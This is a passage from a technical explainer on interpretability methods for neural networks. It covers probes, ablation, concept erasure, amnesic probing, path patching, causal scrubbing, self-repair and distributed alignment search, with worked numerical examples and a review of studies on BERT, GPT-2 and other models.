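A probe at one location can miss information that a component gets by combining several locations. In the earlier XOR example, where one wire carries a message bit *M* XOR a random key and another carries the key, a probe on either wire alone predicts *M* no better than chance.

Conditioning on one other signal solves this case, but Venkatesh and colleagues show that it fails with two keys. If three wires carry M XOR K₁ XOR K₂, K₁ and K₂, then any two of them are independent of *M*, although all three together determine it. Conditioning on all the other wires fails when wires are duplicated, so their definition allows any set of them. Information about *M* flows on wire *i* if

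I(M; Xᵢ | X_S) > 0 for some set *S* of other wires at the same step,

where Xᵢ is the signal on wire *i* and X_S is the set of signals on the wires in *S*. The set may be empty, so the definition includes wires that reveal something about *M* on their own.

This definition guarantees that information cannot vanish from the whole system and later reappear. To see why, add up the information that *n* wires carry together:

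I(M; X₁, …, Xₙ) = I(M; X₁) + I(M; X₂ | X₁) + … + I(M; Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

If no wire carries information about *M* under the definition, every term on the right is zero. The wires are then jointly independent of *M*, and so is anything later nodes compute from them. Venkatesh and colleagues also prove that if a node's output depends on *M*, at least one path leads from where *M* entered to that node, with every wire on it carrying information about *M*. An auditor who could observe every wire could therefore trace a leak back to its source.

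Under this definition, information about *M* flows on the wire that carries the key, even though the node that generated the key never received *M*. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an *orphan*. No purely observational measure can avoid this result, because M XOR key and the key have the same statistical relationship to *M*. An auditor could therefore suspect a part of the network that has no access to the outside information. A node may also receive information about *M* and ignore it, so meeting the definition doesn't show that the node uses the information.

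Checking the definition directly is rarely practical. With *n* wires, each wire has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of other wires. That is 512 sets for ten wires, but a 1,233-digit number for a layer with 4,096 activations. Testing large sets also takes a lot of data, because twenty binary signals have about a million combinations and the tester needs many examples of each one that matters. Testing only some of the sets can reveal a flow but cannot rule one out.

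The sum above implies that at least one wire carries information about *M* exactly when all the wires together do, so a tester can save work by training one probe on everything that enters the component. This probe doesn't show which wire carries the information, and it must be nonlinear to recover a bit hidden by XOR.

### When probes and interventions disagree

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes can read a concept's category from a language model's activations, and whether changing the corresponding directions changes the words the model predicts. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests. Probes on Qwen3 14B were often reasonably accurate, but changing the directions had little effect on its predictions.

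Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they found the direction that separates the average activation for text from the average for images. They then removed some or all of each activation's component along that direction while the model solved written problems. They compared the effects on logic tasks and spatial tasks, such as deciding whether a set of directions leads back to the start.

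Ordinary probes did not help identify the layers where the direction mattered. In Chameleon-7B, probes distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, probably because the problems use different words, such as "left" in navigation and "True" in logic. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered the model's navigation accuracy from 47.2% to 34.0%, but accuracy was 48.0% when the direction was removed at layer 20.

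In another model, BAGEL, a direction was informative to a probe but had no selective effect. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, each with its own direction. A probe given only the position along the understanding direction distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with 73% accuracy, clearly better than with random directions. Removing 30% of the component along that direction harmed logic 7.3 points more than navigation, a difference within the range of chance. Removing half of the component along the generation direction harmed navigation 16.8 points more than logic.

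BAGEL seems to use information from the understanding pathway for both navigation and logic tasks. When the researchers removed 16 directions from that pathway, accuracy fell by 20 points on navigation and 32 on logic. But none of the directions tested affects spatial reasoning selectively.

Qwen3-VL-8B appears to show the reverse, a direction that has a large effect but that a probe can hardly read. Removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, from 82.2%, and barely changed accuracy on logic puzzles. A probe on this direction distinguished navigation from logic with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Comparing the direction's effect with the probe's accuracy isn't quite fair, because the probe's task involved navigation, and removing the direction hardly affected navigation in this model. The direction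 may carry plenty of information about coloured objects without separating navigation problems from logic problems.

To prevent probes from relying on vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also trained some on navigation problems alone. These probes predicted whether the end point was ahead of or behind the start. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% across ten models, while always giving the more common answer would score 67%. The probe on Emu3 reached 90%, although the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation questions correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 represents the end point but does not use it.

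That conclusion seems too strong. Guessing on a yes/no question gives about 50%, so a score below 20% suggests that Emu3 often gave no valid answer. The probe also worked best on the embedding layer, at the start of the network, so it may have estimated the end point from simple cues in the prompt instead of reading a result that Emu3 had computed.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) provides a more closely matched comparison, using a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B is processing a true statement. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the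 same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

The features that mattered only to the probe mainly affected the probe's reading. But the probe still helped narrow the search for features that affect the model's output. When Tiwari and colleagues combined its weights with data on how the features activate, they found substantially more of these features than with the weights alone. They still had to intervene on the candidates to learn which ones the model used.

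## Removing or replacing activations inside the model

To test whether a component uses the outside information that a probe finds in an activation, a tester can remove or replace that activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes. It is difficult to remove the outside information without also damaging information about the designated input or giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

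### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Ablation* overwrites an activation so that it no longer makes its usual contribution. The replacement is typically zero, the activation's average over a dataset, or its value on another random input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that the choice affects which claim the experiment tests. Zero ablation shows how a slightly different model without this part would behave. Mean ablation keeps the part's average contribution but removes its variation between inputs. Resampling keeps the variation but breaks its link to the current input, so it tests whether the output depends on the information the activation carries about that input.

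Resampling best suits a test of whether the model uses outside information, but an ordinary random draw usually replaces information about the designated input *D* as well. The tester should draw only from inputs with the same *D*, or resample a location that carries only *Z*.

In the two-bit example, component B outputs *D* XOR *Z*, and the effect of replacing *Z* depends on the replacement value. Setting *Z* to zero changes nothing in the half of cases where *Z* was already zero. Setting it to its mean, 0.5, gives B an input for which XOR is undefined. A trained network would still produce an output, but from a value it never received in training. Replacing *Z* with an independent draw, as Janzing and colleagues proposed, makes the output 0 or 1 with equal probability.

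Zero can be just as unnatural. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert. If a neuron has activation *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, then a replacement value *v* has the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

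The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where the activation supports neither answer. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to zero then gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2. Zero ablation therefore produces a stronger "false" signal than a false statement would, rather than silencing the neuron.

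Resampled activations are normal individually, but they can be inconsistent with the network's other activations. For example, an activation from a bird with a grey head may end up alongside activations that still reflect a brown head.

### Concept erasure

Replacing a whole activation also removes whatever it carries about the designated input. *Concept erasure* aims to remove one property and leave the rest.

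*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) does this with linear probes. The tester trains a probe to predict the property and then removes the probe's direction *w* from every activation, replacing *h* with

h − (w·h / w·w) w.

That probe now gives every activation the same score. The property may still be readable from other directions, so the tester trains a new probe on the modified activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

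*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which needs no repeated training. It relies on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions that correlate with the property, and finally reverses the rescaling:

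r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, *W* does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and *P* projects onto the directions that correlate with the property. For a property with two values, let δ be the difference between the two average activations and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes

r(h) = h − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

This formula works because the two averages differ by δ and the amounts it subtracts from them also differ by δ, so the results are equal.

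The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose an activation consists of two independent fair bits and the property is their XOR. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) whether the property is 0 or 1, so erasure leaves the activations unchanged, even though the two bits together determine the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased activations with nonlinear predictors. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may still use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

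Erasure can also remove too much. Component A outputs *D* and never receives *Z*, which matches *D* in 90% of cases. Suppose a tester erases *Z* from an activation in A that holds only *D*. The activation averages 0.1 when *Z* is 0 and 0.9 when *Z* is 1. Because the activation is a single number, the method can equalise these averages only by setting every activation to 0.5. This destroys A's output, so A appears to use *Z*. Erasing *Z* separately among cases with the same *D* avoids the error, because within each group the average activation is already the same for both values of *Z*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studies a related constraint that applies within each class of the main task.

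For some properties, such as gender and occupation, it is unclear what removal should mean because they have no natural "absent" value. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses erasure only on a dataset of medical symptoms, which a patient can lack.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT relies on grammatical properties when it predicts words. They removed a property from the final activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured the fall in accuracy. Removing any directions from the activations can lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. If that lowers accuracy as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

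Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess, but removing phrase-boundary information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample for this comparison.

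The random control also exposed a weakness of INLP. To erase information about the grammatical relations between words, INLP removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information in particular.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments with gentler methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1% before.

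| Property removed | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | Least-squares erasure | Random directions, as many as least-squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases. Removing the targeted directions always did more damage than removing random ones with least-squares erasure and with mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class based on the class averages. INLP's 85-point drop for grammatical relations therefore seems to have come mostly from damage to other information, and the real effect may be closer to 7 points.

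However, the random control is easy to pass when a method removes few directions. Least-squares erasure removed 41 directions for grammatical relations, and removing 41 random directions hardly affects BERT. The targeted directions distinguish words, so removing them might harm BERT regardless of the property they were chosen for. A stricter control would remove an unrelated property that varies as strongly.

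Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the lost property is enough to explain the damage. In the repeat experiments, accuracy recovered to about 97% after least-squares erasure, but to only 87% after INLP removed grammatical relations. Since 97% is higher than the original 94%, retraining evidently taught the model to exploit the labels, so the recovery doesn't prove that the original model used them.

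### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how well an intervention works before drawing conclusions from its effect. *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes the target property as intended, and *selectivity* is how little it changes another property. They estimate both with validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. Hewitt and Liang use the term "selectivity" for a different measure.

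Let P̂ be the probabilities that the validation probe assigns after the intervention, and P* the intended probabilities. The distance between them, δ, is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the intervention sets the property to a new value, P* gives that value a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*).

If the intervention removes a property with *k* possible values, P* gives them all equal probability, and

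completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*).

For example, if the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 90% after the intervention removes grammatical number, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 − δ/*m*, where δ is now the distance between the probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the intervention, and *m* is the largest possible distance. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so the harmonic mean is low.

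The experiment used sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should predict "locks" rather than "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular, and it should do so whether the other noun, "keys", is singular or plural. Canby and colleagues intervened on the subject's number and used the other noun's number to measure selectivity. They made the two numbers independent in the validation probes' training data so that a probe for one would not learn to detect the other. The table shows the final-layer results at each method's most reliable setting.

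| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear change to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so poor directions alone don't explain INLP's low completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. Every English subject is singular or plural, so no real sentence produces an activation without number, and the validation probe was never trained on one. The completeness measure may also exaggerate how much information remains. If the probe gives "plural" a high probability for every sentence, it no longer distinguishes singular from plural, but completeness is still low. The ranking of methods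 also depends on the layer, and nonlinear methods are the most reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers.

Incomplete removal can hide real use, because the component may continue to rely on what is left. Removal can also damage other information, making a component appear to use the removed information when it doesn't. If erasing the head's colour also degrades a tail detector's information about the tail, the detector's output will change even if it doesn't use the head. A tester should therefore check how well both linear and nonlinear probes can still read the head's and tail's colours after the intervention.

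### Patching one activation

*Patching* avoids the need for an "absent" value by using an activation from a chosen source input. The tester runs the model on the source input and saves the activation at one location. The tester then runs the model on a base input, replaces the activation at that location with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute the output from it. This output is compared with that of an ordinary run on the base input. A tester can patch a whole layer, one attention head, or a learned subspace of the activations.

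A test for outside information should use a source and base that have the same designated input but differ in *Z*. For the tail detector, these could be two edited photographs with identical tails, one with a brown head and one with a grey head. If patching changes the output, the detector responds to some difference between the photographs at the patched location, and that difference must come from the outside information because the photographs are otherwise the same.

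If patching an activation leaves the output unchanged, this rules out only the patched location, since the information may take another route. Patching also affects every later component that uses the activation, so a changed output doesn't show which connection carried the effect.

### Following one route with path patching

*Path patching* changes only what one component receives from another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to their input:

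G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. The researchers give each path its own copy:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ sends it, they replace x₃ with another input and leave the other copies alone, so f₀'s direct contribution to the output, through x₁, stays the same.

The same idea separates outside information that reaches the component directly from information that passes through the designated input. Suppose *Z* helps to determine *D*, and the component may also read *Z* directly. Its output is f(D(Z), Z), which becomes f(D(z₁), z₂) when the two uses of *Z* are given separate copies. The component violates the channel restriction if its output responds to z₂. A response to z₁ is compatible with reading only *D*. The table shows this test applied to the two-bit components when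 *D* is a faulty copy of *Z*, with any copying error left in place.

| Change | A, which outputs *D* | B, which outputs *D* XOR *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| Flip *Z* on both routes | Output flips | No change |
| Flip *Z* only on the route through *D* | Output flips | Output flips |
| Flip *Z* only on the direct route | No change | Output flips |

Flipping *Z* everywhere gives the wrong channel verdict for both components. Flipping it only on the direct route gives the right one.

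Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to *induction heads*, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Nathan" and later has "N", an induction head looks back to the earlier "N" and copies what followed. A simple hypothesis is that the head's query, which guides where it looks, depends only on the current token, and that its value, the content it copies, depends only on the copied token. To test this, the researchers fed unrelated text to every path that the hypothesis calls irrelevant. They then calculated

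proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss under the hypothesis) / (average change when everything passing through the induction heads comes from unrelated text),

counting increases and decreases in loss alike.

In a two-layer model, the claim about the query explained 48.7% and the claim about the value 64.1% when the permitted token could reach the head only directly. When first-layer heads could also pass on information from that token, the figures rose to 72.6% and 86.2%. Much of the apparent outside information therefore came from the permitted token by another route. The remaining 27% and 14% suggest that the heads also use other tokens, but some of this remainder may be an artefact because the test places one token in an unrelated text, which the first layer may process abnormally.

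### Causal scrubbing

If a component uses only *D*, replacing everything else should leave its behaviour intact. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced, tests that prediction. The tester first makes a claim about which parts of the network matter and what each represents. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing activations in every way consistent with the claim. For a part claimed to represent some fact, it takes the activation from a random input for which that fact is the same. For instance, if a part supposedly checks whether the first number exceeds 3, its activation for an input starting with 8 can replace its activation for one starting with 5. For parts claimed to be irrelevant, the algorithm can use any random input.

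The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_shuffled) / (L_model − L_shuffled),

where L_shuffled is the loss when the outputs are paired with labels at random. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged.

Suppose that brown and grey tails are equally common and that 90% of birds have a head the same colour as their tail. A detector of tail colour uses the tail in the 80% of photographs where it is sharp, and reports the head's colour in the other 20%. Its error rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. To test the claim that the detector uses only the tail, the tester keeps each tail and takes the head from a random photograph. The detector is now wrong in half of the blurred cases, so its error rate rises to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The loss recovered is (10 − 50)/(2 − 50) = 83%, which looks like strong support for the claim even though the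 detector relies entirely on the head in a fifth of the photographs.

A vaguer claim would score even higher. If the tester claims only that the detector's output represents the tail's colour, the algorithm may swap the output for one from any photograph with the same tail colour. The average error stays at 2%, so the loss recovered is 100%. The test can detect the dependence only if the tester lists the tail and the head as separate inputs.

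Errors can also cancel out when averaged. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that sums a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is 1 or −1 with equal probability. To test the false claim that this number is irrelevant, causal scrubbing replaces it at random. The error stays at 2 in half the cases, falls to 0 in a quarter and rises to 4 in the other quarter. The average is still 2, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the results case by case would expose the problem. Comparing the component's outputs before and after scrubbing, without using the labels, is an even better test for outside information.

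Another loophole is that the tester may rewrite the model as any program that gives the same results on the test data. This helps express detailed claims, but Chan and colleagues consider it one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. If a classifier makes no errors on the data, its loss is always zero, so the tester could replace the whole calculation with the number 0, and every claim about which inputs matter would pass. Similarly, if heads and tails always match in the data, the tester could rewrite a detector that reads the head as one that reads the tail. The test data should therefore include birds whose heads and tails differ, and the rewriting should not change which inputs the component reads.

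A failed test can be more conclusive than a passed one. If changing only the outside information changes the component's output, the component uses that information, though perhaps only in combinations that never occur in practice.

### Self-repair

Even a well-designed ablation can have little effect if the rest of the network compensates for the missing part. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the *logit* (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred word. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the sole cause of self-repair.

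Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was erratic. For a given head, it was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's contribution on others, where removing the head improved the prediction.

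Some of the compensation requires no reaction from later heads or neurons. Before computing logits, a language model divides its activations by a factor *S* that reflects their overall size. Ablation often makes the activations smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and the division amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else reacts,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

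Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head, on the tokens where its direct contribution was largest, S′ was smaller than S in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

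Specific backup heads can also compensate for a removal. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" with the help of three attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' individual effects.

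Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring how much each head mattered in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by the increase. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the increase depends on which heads are missing.

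Later parts may not be switching on in response to the damage, however. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of them already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens when the signal does. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. For each later direction *r*, they fitted the line

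E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where E_r is the direction's contribution to the correct answer, λ is the dose defined earlier, own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ_r measures how strongly the direction responds. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The lines also predicted contributions at doses left out of the fit, with no sign of a threshold at which a backup switches on.

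This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases tested, but it covers only one task and directions linked to words about truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation there, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, so the causes probably vary between tasks or parts of a network.

Self-repair can make a source of outside information look unused. Suppose the head's colour reaches a tail detector through two internal routes, either of which is enough. Ablating one route at a time changes nothing, so a tester might conclude that the detector uses neither. Ablating both together would reveal the dependence, but the tester has to locate them first. Gong and colleagues' method can find the second route only once the tester has identified the first. Changing the head in the photograph alters the information on both routes at once, so the tester doesn't need to locate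 either.

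## Learned interventions that create effects the model does not produce

Patching a whole activation replaces everything it encodes, but a tester may want to change only one piece of information, such as the colour of a bird's head. Many researchers expect a network to represent such a property along a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than in a single dedicated neuron. They therefore patch one direction, or a *subspace* spanned by several, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Training can find a direction that changes the output as the tester predicted when patched, but the patch may work through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

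### How distributed alignment search chooses a direction

Let h_b be the activation in the base run and h_s the activation in the source run, and let *v* be a direction of length 1. Patching along *v* produces the activation

h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v.

This has the source's position along *v* and the base's position along every direction at right angles to *v*.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns *v* by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The tester first writes a simple algorithm that might explain the model's answers, with a variable for the information of interest. For a tail detector suspected of using the head, the algorithm might be "report the head's colour". For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives the answer expected if the variable took its value from the source. DAS patches along *v* and adjusts *v* to bring the model's output closer to that answer.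 To patch a subspace, DAS learns a rotation of the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back.

The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. A high score seems to show that the model uses the information, because DAS, unlike a probe, selects a direction by its effect on the output.

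### A dormant pathway in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how that inference can fail. Their example is a network that takes a number *x*, sets three neurons to (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3 = x.

Neuron 1 carries *x* but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 is connected but *dormant*, meaning it has the same value for every input. Only neuron 3 passes *x* to the output. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

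| What is patched | Neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, *v* is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source and base differ by 4 in neuron 1 and by 0 in neuron 2, so they differ by 4/√2 along *v*. The patch multiplies this difference by *v* and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base activation. The difference in neuron 1 therefore changes the output through neuron 2, even though neuron 2 is zero for every input without the patch.

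This network's output does depend on *x*, so the patch is misleading only about how *x* affects the output. Deleting neuron 3 gives a clear case of a patch imitating an influence that *x* does not have. The network then outputs 0 for every input, but patching along the same direction still raises the output to 4.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task described earlier. The answer in this task is the name that appears only once. The attention heads that retrieve "Mary" rely on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to look for this signal in one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

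They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how much the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell. A fall of 100% would mean that the two names had equal logits on average. For comparison, they repeated the experiment on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| What is patched | MLP | Residual stream |
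|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The learned direction in the MLP nearly halved the logit difference, while patching the MLP's whole activation slightly increased it.

The tester can check whether a dormant pathway is responsible by splitting the direction into a part that is disconnected from the MLP's output and a part that is connected to it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. If removing the disconnected part destroys the effect, as it largely did here, the direction probably relies on a dormant pathway. The tester can also compare how much the two parts vary between inputs. In the MLP, the disconnected part distinguished the two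 name orders much more clearly than the connected part.

The residual-stream direction passed the first check. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something later in the model, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if the three main name-retrieving heads don't read it. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because, at a given position, all information from earlier layers must pass through it.

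The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction in this random MLP, and added the change this direction caused there to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the MLP's place in the network than on anything it learned.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

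Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects are real facts about how a network responds and may reveal "latent causal structure".

One objection to the first check is that it would also reject neuron 3 in the small network, which plainly carries the signal. Lowering neuron 2 by 1 and raising neuron 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of neuron 3's own direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the original effect.

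This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected this to make neuron 3 look even worse, but it brings the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling (2.6 without it), so the check still fails to separate the two. The small network has only one connected dimension, so the connected part of any direction is the same after rescaling. The check should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 connected dimensions. But even there, a direction that the model uses can have a disconnected part, because activations don't have to vary only along connected dimensions.

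Wu and colleagues also question whether DAS found anything in the MLP. DAS's interchange intervention accuracy there was only 4.2%, while GPT-2 answers about 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for a single part of the model, because several attention heads contribute to the signal and changing one contribution may not flip the answer.

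In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This experiment is easier to criticise because, as Wu and colleagues say, a direction trained on one pair may show only that some patch can produce that answer. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used names, objects, places and sentence templates that were absent from training.

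The dispute is about what counts as part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because describing the same three neurons in rotated coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In real models, they base the distinction on the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs, which seem to do different jobs. They think it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two pathways that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. Wu and colleagues accept that one network can have several correct descriptions, just as *x* − *x* + *x* copies *x* in two ways.

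A component uses outside information if changing that information changes the component's output. When pathways cancel, only their net effect reaches the output. If a patch activates a dormant pathway that ordinary changes to the information never activate, the patch's effect is not evidence that the component uses the information.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream passed the check for a dormant pathway, but it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the whole activation, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call *whole-state patching*. Their paper, *Whose Effect Is It?*, explains how this can happen.

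Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, which means treating the output as a linear function of the activation, whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along *d*, a direction of length 1, moves the activation by (d·Δ)d and changes the output by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

The components of Δ along the directions of an orthogonal basis add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ. The effect of one component can therefore exceed w·Δ only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

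Suppose an activation has two components. A change in the input shifts the activation by Δ = (2, 0), which affects only the first component, but the output depends on both components, with weights w = (3, 4).

| What is patched | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6 |
| Direction (2, 1)/√5 | (1.6, 0.8) | 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 8 |
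| Direction (1, −2)/√5 | (0.4, −0.8) | 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.8 = −2 |

The first direction has a larger effect than the whole because it raises the second number by 0.8, which the input never does. The second direction cancels that rise. Patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the input moves the activation, gives 6, so a tester who looked only at the 8 might wrongly think the first direction had isolated the relevant information especially well.

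For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect comes from the direction midway between Δ and *w*. If the angle between them is θ and less than 90°, the ratio of this effect to that of the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

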